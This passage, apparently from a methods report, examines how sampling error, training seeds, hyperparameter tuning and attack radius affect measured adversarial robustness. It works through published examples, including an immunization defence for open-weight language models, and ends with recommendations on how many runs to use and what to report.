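| 5% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |

Sampling error is largest when half the pictures survive the attack and almost disappears when the share that survive is near zero, much like the spread between runs. A robustness curve measured on 100 pictures, as in Le and Cao, would therefore have wide error bands in the middle and narrow ones at the reference radius, even if every run produced the same network.

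*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was 57.2% under an attack with 100 steps and no restarts, and 52.9% with 1,000 restarts. The test with restarts used only 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The choice of images could explain a point or two of the 4.3-point drop, but probably not all of it.

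The formula describes how far a score may be from the network's accuracy on all similar pictures, not how much scores differ between runs tested on the same pictures. Jordan's fully trained CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42% on 10,000 unmodified pictures. The formula gives 0.23 points for that accuracy, but the networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The spread was smaller because most pictures are easy or hard for every run and so contribute almost nothing to the differences.

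Jordan derived a better formula for tasks with two classes. If a share e of predictions is wrong on average, the variance between runs is about e/(2n), roughly half of what the usual formula gives when e is small. The formula assumes that the true accuracy hardly varies and that the runs are well calibrated as a group. For example, of the pictures that 30 to 40% of runs call a cat, 30 to 40% should be cats. On 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, the formula closely matched the measured variances. Jordan's experiments do not address whether attacked pictures satisfy the calibration condition.

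### Comparing networks on the same pictures

When two networks are tested on the same images, their scores share much of the sampling error. An unusually hard test set lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes less. Treating the scores as independent therefore usually overstates the uncertainty in that difference.

A paired comparison looks at each picture separately. Let b be the share of pictures that only the first network survives and c the share that only the second survives. The difference in robust accuracy is b − c. For a single picture, the difference is 1, −1 or 0, and its square averages b + c, so the standard error of the overall difference is

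√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose that two networks score 52% and 50% on the same 1,000 pictures. If we treat the scores as independent, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points and could easily be chance. But if only the second network fails on 4% of the pictures and only the first fails on 2%, the paired standard error is 0.8 points and the difference is probably real. Pairing helps less if the networks disagree on 30% of the pictures instead of 6%, because the paired standard error is then 1.7 points.

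A paired comparison shows whether two particular networks differ, but not whether their training methods do, because another seed could give a different result. It also doesn't remove the attack's error, which may be larger for one network than for the other, as it was for MART and RST under PGD.

### Dividing the variance

Suppose that someone picks hyperparameters at random, trains with a random seed, draws a fresh set of test pictures and runs an attack with its own seed. The variance of the resulting score is a sum of four parts:

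total = hyperparameters + training seed + test sample + attack seed

The hyperparameter part is the variance of the average score across settings. The training-seed part is the variance between runs with the same setting, averaged over settings, for scores measured on an unlimited number of pictures. The rest of the variance comes from the test sample and the attack's seed. The term p(1 − p)/n covers both, because a borderline picture adds randomness through both its selection and the attack's seed.

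The rough division below is for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an attack radius of 8/255. The hyperparameter figure is the standard deviation over the three weight decays that Pang and colleagues tried on WRN-34-10. The seed figure comes from Du and colleagues' three runs of the same architecture. The attack figure is the largest that Wu and colleagues report for PGD on networks without an added defence or added noise, and this report treats it as a standard deviation.

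| Source | Standard deviation with 10,000 pictures (points) | Share of variance with 10,000 pictures | Share of variance with 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters (weight decay) | 3.6 | 97% | 34% |
| Training seed | 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Test sample | 0.5 | 2% | 65% |
| Attack seed | 0.04 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

Weight decay accounts for almost all of the variance with 10,000 pictures, but with 100, most of it comes from the choice of pictures. The shares also depend on the settings tried. A narrower range of weight decays would reduce the share in the first row, and the share in the second row would be far larger for Le and Cao's ordinarily trained MNIST networks.

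If every run uses the same pictures, as is usual, part of the sampling error is common to all of them and drops out of the observed spread. To remove the rest, Jordan subtracts the variance that independent mistakes explain, where eᵢ is again the share of runs that fail on picture i:

true variance between runs ≈ observed variance − Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/n²

The exact formula multiplies the result by n/(n − 1). Jordan's four-epoch networks had an observed standard deviation of 0.56 points. Independent mistakes alone would give 0.22, so subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of √(0.56² − 0.22²), or about 0.52 points. The same subtraction works for robust accuracy, because the network still classifies each attacked image either correctly or incorrectly.

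Estimating the true variance can also reveal changes that are barely visible in the raw scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. Hyperparameters can therefore change how much the seed affects the score, as well as the average score.

None of these calculations removes an attack's systematic error. If an attack overestimates every run's robust accuracy by ten points, the variance doesn't change, and averaging over more runs or more images only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. If the overestimate differs between runs, those differences are counted in the training-seed part of the variance and look like real differences in robustness.

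## Comparing and reporting robustness

The robustness ranking of two training methods can reverse at a different attack radius or from one training run to the next. A comparison that uses one radius and one network per method cannot reveal either reversal.

### One reference radius or the whole curve

Testing at one customary radius lets researchers compare a new CIFAR-10 score at 8/255 with dozens of earlier ones. It also stops them from waiting until they see the results to choose the radius that favors their own method. The test usually matches the training as well. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticisms that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested networks against kinds of perturbation they had not been trained on and used excessively large radii.

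Testing at a fairly large radius also reveals weak attacks. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained network scores 94.78% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% at 8/255, and an ordinarily trained ImageNet network also scores 0.00% at 4/255. If a new attack leaves such a network with 20% accuracy at these radii, the attack is probably faulty. A lucky seed or setting can't noticeably raise the network's score there, because every run scores about zero.

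But that agreement arises only because robust accuracy is near its minimum, and it can hide real differences at smaller radii. Pang and colleagues' results for weight decay show that a fortunate choice of training settings can still make adversarially trained networks look more robust at the reference radius.

The smaller spread at a large radius does not even make methods easier to tell apart. Suppose that a new method lengthens every distance by 10%, and that a common factor with a standard deviation of 15% separates the runs. By the tangent approximation,

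gain from the method ≈ 0.10 × ε f(ε)

spread between runs ≈ 0.15 × ε f(ε)

A larger radius shrinks both the gain and the spread, and the gain stays at two thirds of the spread wherever the approximation holds. For the invented network from earlier, the gain is 5.4 points and the spread 8.1 at a radius of one level, compared with 1.4 and 2.1 at three levels.

### Rankings that depend on the radius

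Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single radius, and only five examined a wide range. To find out whether this matters, they took five published CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture and attacked them with PGD. The "robust loss" in the table comes from proven limits on the network's output, and the margin penalty pushes decision boundaries away from the data. Robust accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

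| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |
| Margin penalty and adversarial | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Ordinary training came last at every radius, but the order of the other four methods changed with the radius. Adversarial training was first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255.

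Each method has only one network here, so some of these rankings could change with the seed. For example, the adversarially trained network and the last one in the table are only one point apart at 8/255. The main reversal is less likely to change, because adversarial training beat the robust loss by 5 points at 1/255 and lost to it by 19 points at 8/255, while seeds usually change the score of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by less than one point.

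Testing at a few more radii reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two separate sets of radii, there are data and two classifiers for which the first classifier has lower error at every radius in one set and the second has lower error at every radius in the other. In their simplest example, one classifier makes no errors at some radius and fails on every input at twice that radius, while the other fails on half the inputs at both.

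In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues repeated the exercise with 30 published robust networks, ranking them by AutoAttack scores at ten radii. On CIFAR-10 in the Euclidean norm, 17 of 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking as the radius changed. On ImageNet in the maximum norm, all ten networks moved at least two places.

Some of this reordering may not be real. The evaluation used 1,000 images per dataset, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Where many networks score close to zero, a few images can move a network several places in the ranking. The CIFAR-10 pool also mixes networks trained against different norms, which probably makes crossings more common than they would be among networks trained against the same norm. In the maximum norm, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks whose curves crossed beyond the reference radius,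 so most of the reordering in that norm presumably happened at smaller radii or among near ties.

### An index without a radius

Scionis and colleagues therefore propose ranking networks by the area under the whole robustness curve. Their Defense Optimality Index divides this area by the area under a "defense frontier", the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the pool's best network for that image.

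The area has a simple meaning. In a test set of N pictures, a picture with a distance of two levels adds 1/N to the height of the curve from radius zero to radius two, and so adds 2/N to the area. Summing over all pictures gives the average distance, so

index = average distance for this network / average of the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves

The index can rank networks differently from robust accuracy at the reference radius. The ImageNet network with the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 (54.1%) ranked fourth on the index, with 75.0%. The network that ranked first on the index, with 83.9%, classified one fewer image correctly under attack at 4/255.

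The denominator depends on the pool, so adding a very robust network lowers every other network's index without changing their order. The index is also an average, so it does not show how a network's robustness varies across pictures. A network with distances of zero on half the pictures and four levels on the other half has the same index as one with a distance of two levels on every picture. Scionis and colleagues recommend also looking at the curves, with the intended use in mind.

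The index does not account for variation between runs, because each entry is a single published network that was not retrained. If another seed multiplied every distance by 0.85, the index would also fall by 15%. This variation disappears from robust accuracy at some radii, but not from the index. It is probably much smaller for adversarially trained networks, since the spread between seeds in earlier experiments corresponded to a shift of about 1% of the reference radius. Even so, it could easily reverse second and third place on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, where the two indices are 83.8% and 83.7%.

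### A ranking that held on one seed out of three

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much results from a single seed can mislead, although it concerns a different kind of attack. The researchers tried to protect language models whose weights are public. The attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful examples rather than altering an input within a radius, and immunization is training before release that is meant to make this attack harder. The harmful score is the share of answers to 699 malicious questions that an automatic classifier flags as harmful after the attack, so lower is better.

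On the first seed, an existing defence called RepNoise did better than the new one, BECON, in several attack settings. Nguyen and colleagues repeated two of them with two more seeds:

| Attack setting | Defence | Seed 1 (%) | Seed 2 (%) | Seed 3 (%) | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer fine-tuning | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 ± 14.84 |
| Longer fine-tuning | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 ± 1.66 |
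| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 ± 20.06 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 ± 0.79 |

In both settings, RepNoise led on the first seed and trailed on the other two. With the higher learning rate, it led by 25 points on the first seed and trailed by 13 and 9 points on the others.

Three seeds are enough to discredit the first result but too few to establish the opposite one. With longer fine-tuning, BECON's average is 6.8 points better, with a standard error of 8.6 points on the difference. With the higher learning rate, the averages are practically equal. There is stronger evidence that BECON is more stable across seeds. With longer fine-tuning, the measured variances differ by a factor of about 80. If both defences had the same true standard deviation and normally distributed scores, a difference at least that large would occur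 only about 2.5% of the time. With the higher learning rate, the factor is about 640 and the corresponding probability is about 0.3%.

The choice of which results to repeat also matters. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat two further settings in which RepNoise had the lower score on the first seed, or the settings in which BECON had done better. Repeating only a method's unfavourable results corrects for bad luck but not for good luck, so a fair check would repeat all the settings or a random selection of them.

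The same paper suggests how the spread between seeds depends on the test for language models. Before any attack, the harmful score was close to zero and varied little over three seeds, at 0.81 ± 0.30% for a model with standard safety training and 0.67 ± 0.22% for one with BECON. After attacks that mixed harmful examples into an ordinary fine-tuning task, a reduced version of BECON on another model, Qwen2-7B, averaged between 3.6 and 7.3% on three tasks, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5 points. RepNoise's standard deviations of 15 and 20 points came from attacks of intermediate strength. Five defences scored between 1 and 43% after the shortest fine-tuning tested, and between 52 and 59% after the longest. Differences between defences therefore shrink under a very strong attack, much as differences between ordinary image classifiers do at a large radius. Whether the spread between seeds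 also shrinks is unknown, because those results come from one seed.

### A baseline that needed tuning

Factors other than seeds can also overturn a comparison. In 2018, Xuanqing Liu and others introduced Adv-BNN, which applies adversarial training to a Bayesian neural network, and reported that it was more robust than an ordinary network trained adversarially. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, re-examined the claim on STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, and found problems on both sides of the comparison.

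The original attack drew one random set of weights at each step and followed that network's gradient, which can point in an unrepresentative direction. Zimmermann averaged the gradients of several draws. He also adjusted the hyperparameters of the ordinary network and obtained a more robust baseline than the published one. Finally, he retrained Adv-BNN with the averaged attack in the training loop. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows (the ordinary network has no random weights, so it needs only one attack):

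| Network | Clean | Radius 0.035, original attack | Radius 0.035, averaged attack | Radius 0.07, original attack | Radius 0.07, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, retrained | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Under the original attack, Adv-BNN leads the retuned baseline by 7.0 points at the smaller radius and 10.3 at the larger one. Under the averaged attack, it trails by 0.3 and 2.2 points. Switching to this better attack is enough to remove the lead over the retuned baseline, although some of the lead might have remained over the weaker baseline.

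The retrained Adv-BNN is ahead again, by 0.6 and 2.6 points. Zimmermann concedes that this small advantage may come from the choice of hyperparameters. He does not report the spread between runs or how many settings he tried for each network, so this cannot be checked. The averaged attack may also still be too weak, like the gradient averaging that Feng and colleagues corrected in other code.

Tuning a new method more than its baseline can produce a large measured gain even when the new method is no better. Suppose that a method's scores across plausible settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the figure for the three weight decays that Pang and colleagues tried. The best of ten settings is then on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 5.5 points, above the mean. If two methods were identical, trying ten settings for one and a single setting for the other would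 therefore give an expected gain of 5.5 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that each of two methods has a standard deviation of σ between runs, that their true averages differ by Δ, and that someone trains R networks with each. The difference between the two measured averages then has a standard error of

σ √(2/R)

A test at the usual 5% level counts a difference as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for R gives

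R ≈ 2 (2.8 σ/Δ)²

| σ (points) | Δ (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 392 |

The number of runs needed is proportional to (σ/Δ)², so halving the difference one wants to detect quadruples it. Le and Cao measured a spread of 28.9 points on MNIST. With that spread, detecting even the largest published gain they listed (9.85 points) would take 135 runs per method.

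The formula treats σ as known and uses the normal distribution. With real data, one has to estimate σ from the same few runs and use a t-test, which has a higher threshold. This raises the number of runs needed per method from 4 to 6, from 16 to 17, and from 392 to 394. With only four runs per method, the t-test has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the difference in the first row, instead of 80%. A wrong guess at σ can cause a larger error than the normal approximation does. If the true σ is twice the guess, four times as many runs are needed.

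If two methods have different standard deviations, σ₁² + σ₂² replaces 2σ² in the formula. With longer fine-tuning, RepNoise and BECON differ by 6.8 points and have standard deviations of 14.84 and 1.66, respectively. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 38 runs of each method. RepNoise accounts for nearly all of the variance, so giving it most of the runs would reduce the total number needed.

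Some groups recommend a fixed number of runs, and Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues (2026) cite a proposed standard of at least 25 in *Learning to be Reproducible*. With 25 runs per method, an experiment has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.79σ. Ahmed and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.14 points over 20 seeds for the ordinary accuracy of a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, so the detectable difference there is 0.11 points, which is finer than most people need. For certified accuracy in Le and Cao's MNIST networks, the detectable difference is 23 points. It therefore makes more sense to run a small pilot, estimate σ at the intended radius and then choose the number of runs.

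The required training time rises quickly. Ahmed and colleagues trained 280 image classifiers and ran a few hyperparameter searches in about 230 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly 50 minutes per network. At that rate, the eight networks for the first row of the table take under 7 hours, the 32 for the second about 26 hours and the 784 for the third about 640 hours. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps requires about eight times as many gradient computations, which brings the third figure to more than 5,000 hours, not counting test attacks. Few groups would use that much computing time to confirm a one-point gain, but they can still report that their experiment was too small to detect one.

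Reducing the spread would also lower the number of runs needed. Ahmed and colleagues added terms to the loss that penalise abrupt changes between epochs and differences between outputs for pictures of the same class. In the ResNet-14, this reduced the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy from 0.14 to 0.08 points, or by about 42%, which cuts the required number of runs to a third. They did not attack their networks, so it is unknown whether the added terms would also stabilise robust accuracy.

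Using the same seeds for both methods probably doesn't make the comparison much less noisy. Pairing runs by seed reduces noise only if a shared seed tends to raise or lower both scores together. Training is so sensitive to tiny changes that runs of two different methods will probably diverge even from the same seed.

The calculation doesn't work when some runs fail completely, as in catastrophic overfitting, because the scores then form two groups instead of a bell curve. In that case, the share of runs that fail is the useful measure. If one run in ten fails, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so three successful runs are weak evidence that a method is stable.

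### What RobustBench records

Many people use RobustBench to compare models, so its rules influence what researchers measure. According to the documentation for version 1.1.1 of its software, Croce and colleagues accept one trained network per entry and test it with AutoAttack at a fixed radius. The network must have usable gradients, must not solve an optimisation problem for each prediction and must always give the same output for the same input. The last rule excludes Bayesian networks that draw new weights at test time. Each entry records the architecture, the radius, any use of extra training data, the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy reported in the original paper and the accuracy under AutoAttack. It has no field for the number of runs, the spread in their results or the number of settings tried.

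A ranking of individual networks suits someone who wants to download a robust one, because they will use that particular network and not another run of the same recipe. The evaluation is also independent, because Croce and colleagues repeat the AutoAttack test themselves and welcome outside attacks that lower the score. The ranking is a less reliable guide to which training method is better. In the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255, eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten are smaller than one percentage point, and the smallest is 0.33 points, so a new seed could change the order of some neighbours. On ImageNet, the first two networks score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six pictures if the test used 5,000, as in the documentation's example.

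The top networks also differ in size, and some use additional data. Retraining the largest ones several times might take too much compute, but a group that proposes a new method could repeat the comparison with a smaller network and report how much its results vary between training runs.

### What a report should state

The most useful single item to report is each method's robustness curve, from radius zero to a radius at which every network fails. If there are few runs, the plot should show each one as a thin line so that readers can see whether the curves cross. If there are too many lines to read, a band is enough, as long as the caption includes the number of runs and whether the band's edges are a standard deviation from the mean or the extremes. With separate bands for seeds and hyperparameters, readers could have answered several of the questions that Feng and colleagues' plots leave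 open.

Measuring accuracy across all radii need not take much more computation than measuring it at one. Attacks that search for the smallest adversarial change give a distance for each picture, and these distances give the accuracy at every radius. Scionis and colleagues counted forward and backward passes through the network. For their more robust CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack needed up to about 6,700 passes per picture at 8/255, while their largest set of attacks used 12,000 for the whole curve. AutoAttack was still 0.2 points stronger on average at the reference radii in the maximum norm, so it makes sense to report its score there as well.

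They also suggest a way to save computation. Running more attacks can only lower a network's measured robustness curve. If a new network's curve after a low-compute test is already below the established network's curve after the full test, there is no reason to finish testing the new network.

When researchers compare methods at many radii along a curve, the new method may look better at one of them by chance. They can guard against this by choosing one radius for the main comparison before they begin and treating the rest of the curve as descriptive.

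Readers need to know what the figure after a ± sign measures. The NeurIPS conference checklist, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce with their answers, asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how the bars were calculated and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. For nine runs, the standard error is a third of the standard deviation, so mistaking it for the standard deviation makes a method look three times as stable as it is. The checklist also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. For example, the result of 9.60 ± 13.37% in the earlier experiments with two-step PGD training would include negative accuracies. With three runs, authors can print all three scores instead.

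Nguyen and colleagues answered the checklist's question on statistical significance partly by pointing to the variety of their models, datasets and attack settings. Variety helps show that a result is general, but it does not replace repeated runs. A 25-point lead in their single-seed tables reversed with another seed.

Authors should also list the hyperparameter values they tried for each method, including the baseline, and explain how they chose among them. Tuning budgets are equal when each method gets the same number of trials over comparably wide ranges. The final settings can differ, because a learning rate that suits one method may be poor for another. If a training run takes much more computing time for one method than for another, it helps to state whether the budgets were equal in trials or in computing time.

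All choices, including the settings, the stopping epoch and any choice among seeds, should be made on validation images that are not used for the final score. If the differences between runs are all noise, picking the best of ten runs on the test set raises the expected score by about 1.5 standard deviations. Picking on validation images is legitimate, and it can find a better network when a seed's advantage persists, as in Le and Cao's MNIST experiment. But the result then describes the best of ten runs, so the baseline should also be the best of ten, picked in the same way.

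A paper should describe the attack in enough detail for someone else to repeat it: its name and version, the norm, the number of steps and restarts, the step size if it isn't automatic, and how the attack handles any randomness in the network. Next to the score, the paper should give the number of test pictures and explain how they were chosen. Readers can then work out the sampling error. If the paper also lists which pictures each network classified correctly under attack, they can make a paired comparison.

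Here is an invented result in a form that is common in papers:

> Our method reaches 53.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.4% for adversarial training.

The same invented experiment could be reported like this:

> We trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with each method, changing only the seed, which sets the initial weights, data order and augmentation. For each method, we first tried 12 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (listed in the appendix) and chose the best combination and stopping epoch using 5,000 images held back from training. We then ran the standard version of AutoAttack in the maximum norm on all 10,000 test images. At 8/255, the radius we had chosen in advance, robust accuracy was 52.5 ± 0.4% for our method and 51.8 ± 0.3% for adversarial training (mean ± standard deviation across runs). The difference is 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval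 from 0.4 to 1.0. At 4/255, our method was worse, with 70.4 ± 0.3% against 70.9 ± 0.3%. The figure shows the curves of all 20 networks from 0 to 16/255.

The short version compared the best of ten new networks with a below-average run of the baseline, which inflated the gain from 0.7 points to 1.7. It also left out the smaller radius, where the baseline is more robust. The confidence interval in the longer version covers only the variation between seeds, for these settings and test images. Further tests would be needed to find out whether the gain holds on another dataset or with a larger network.
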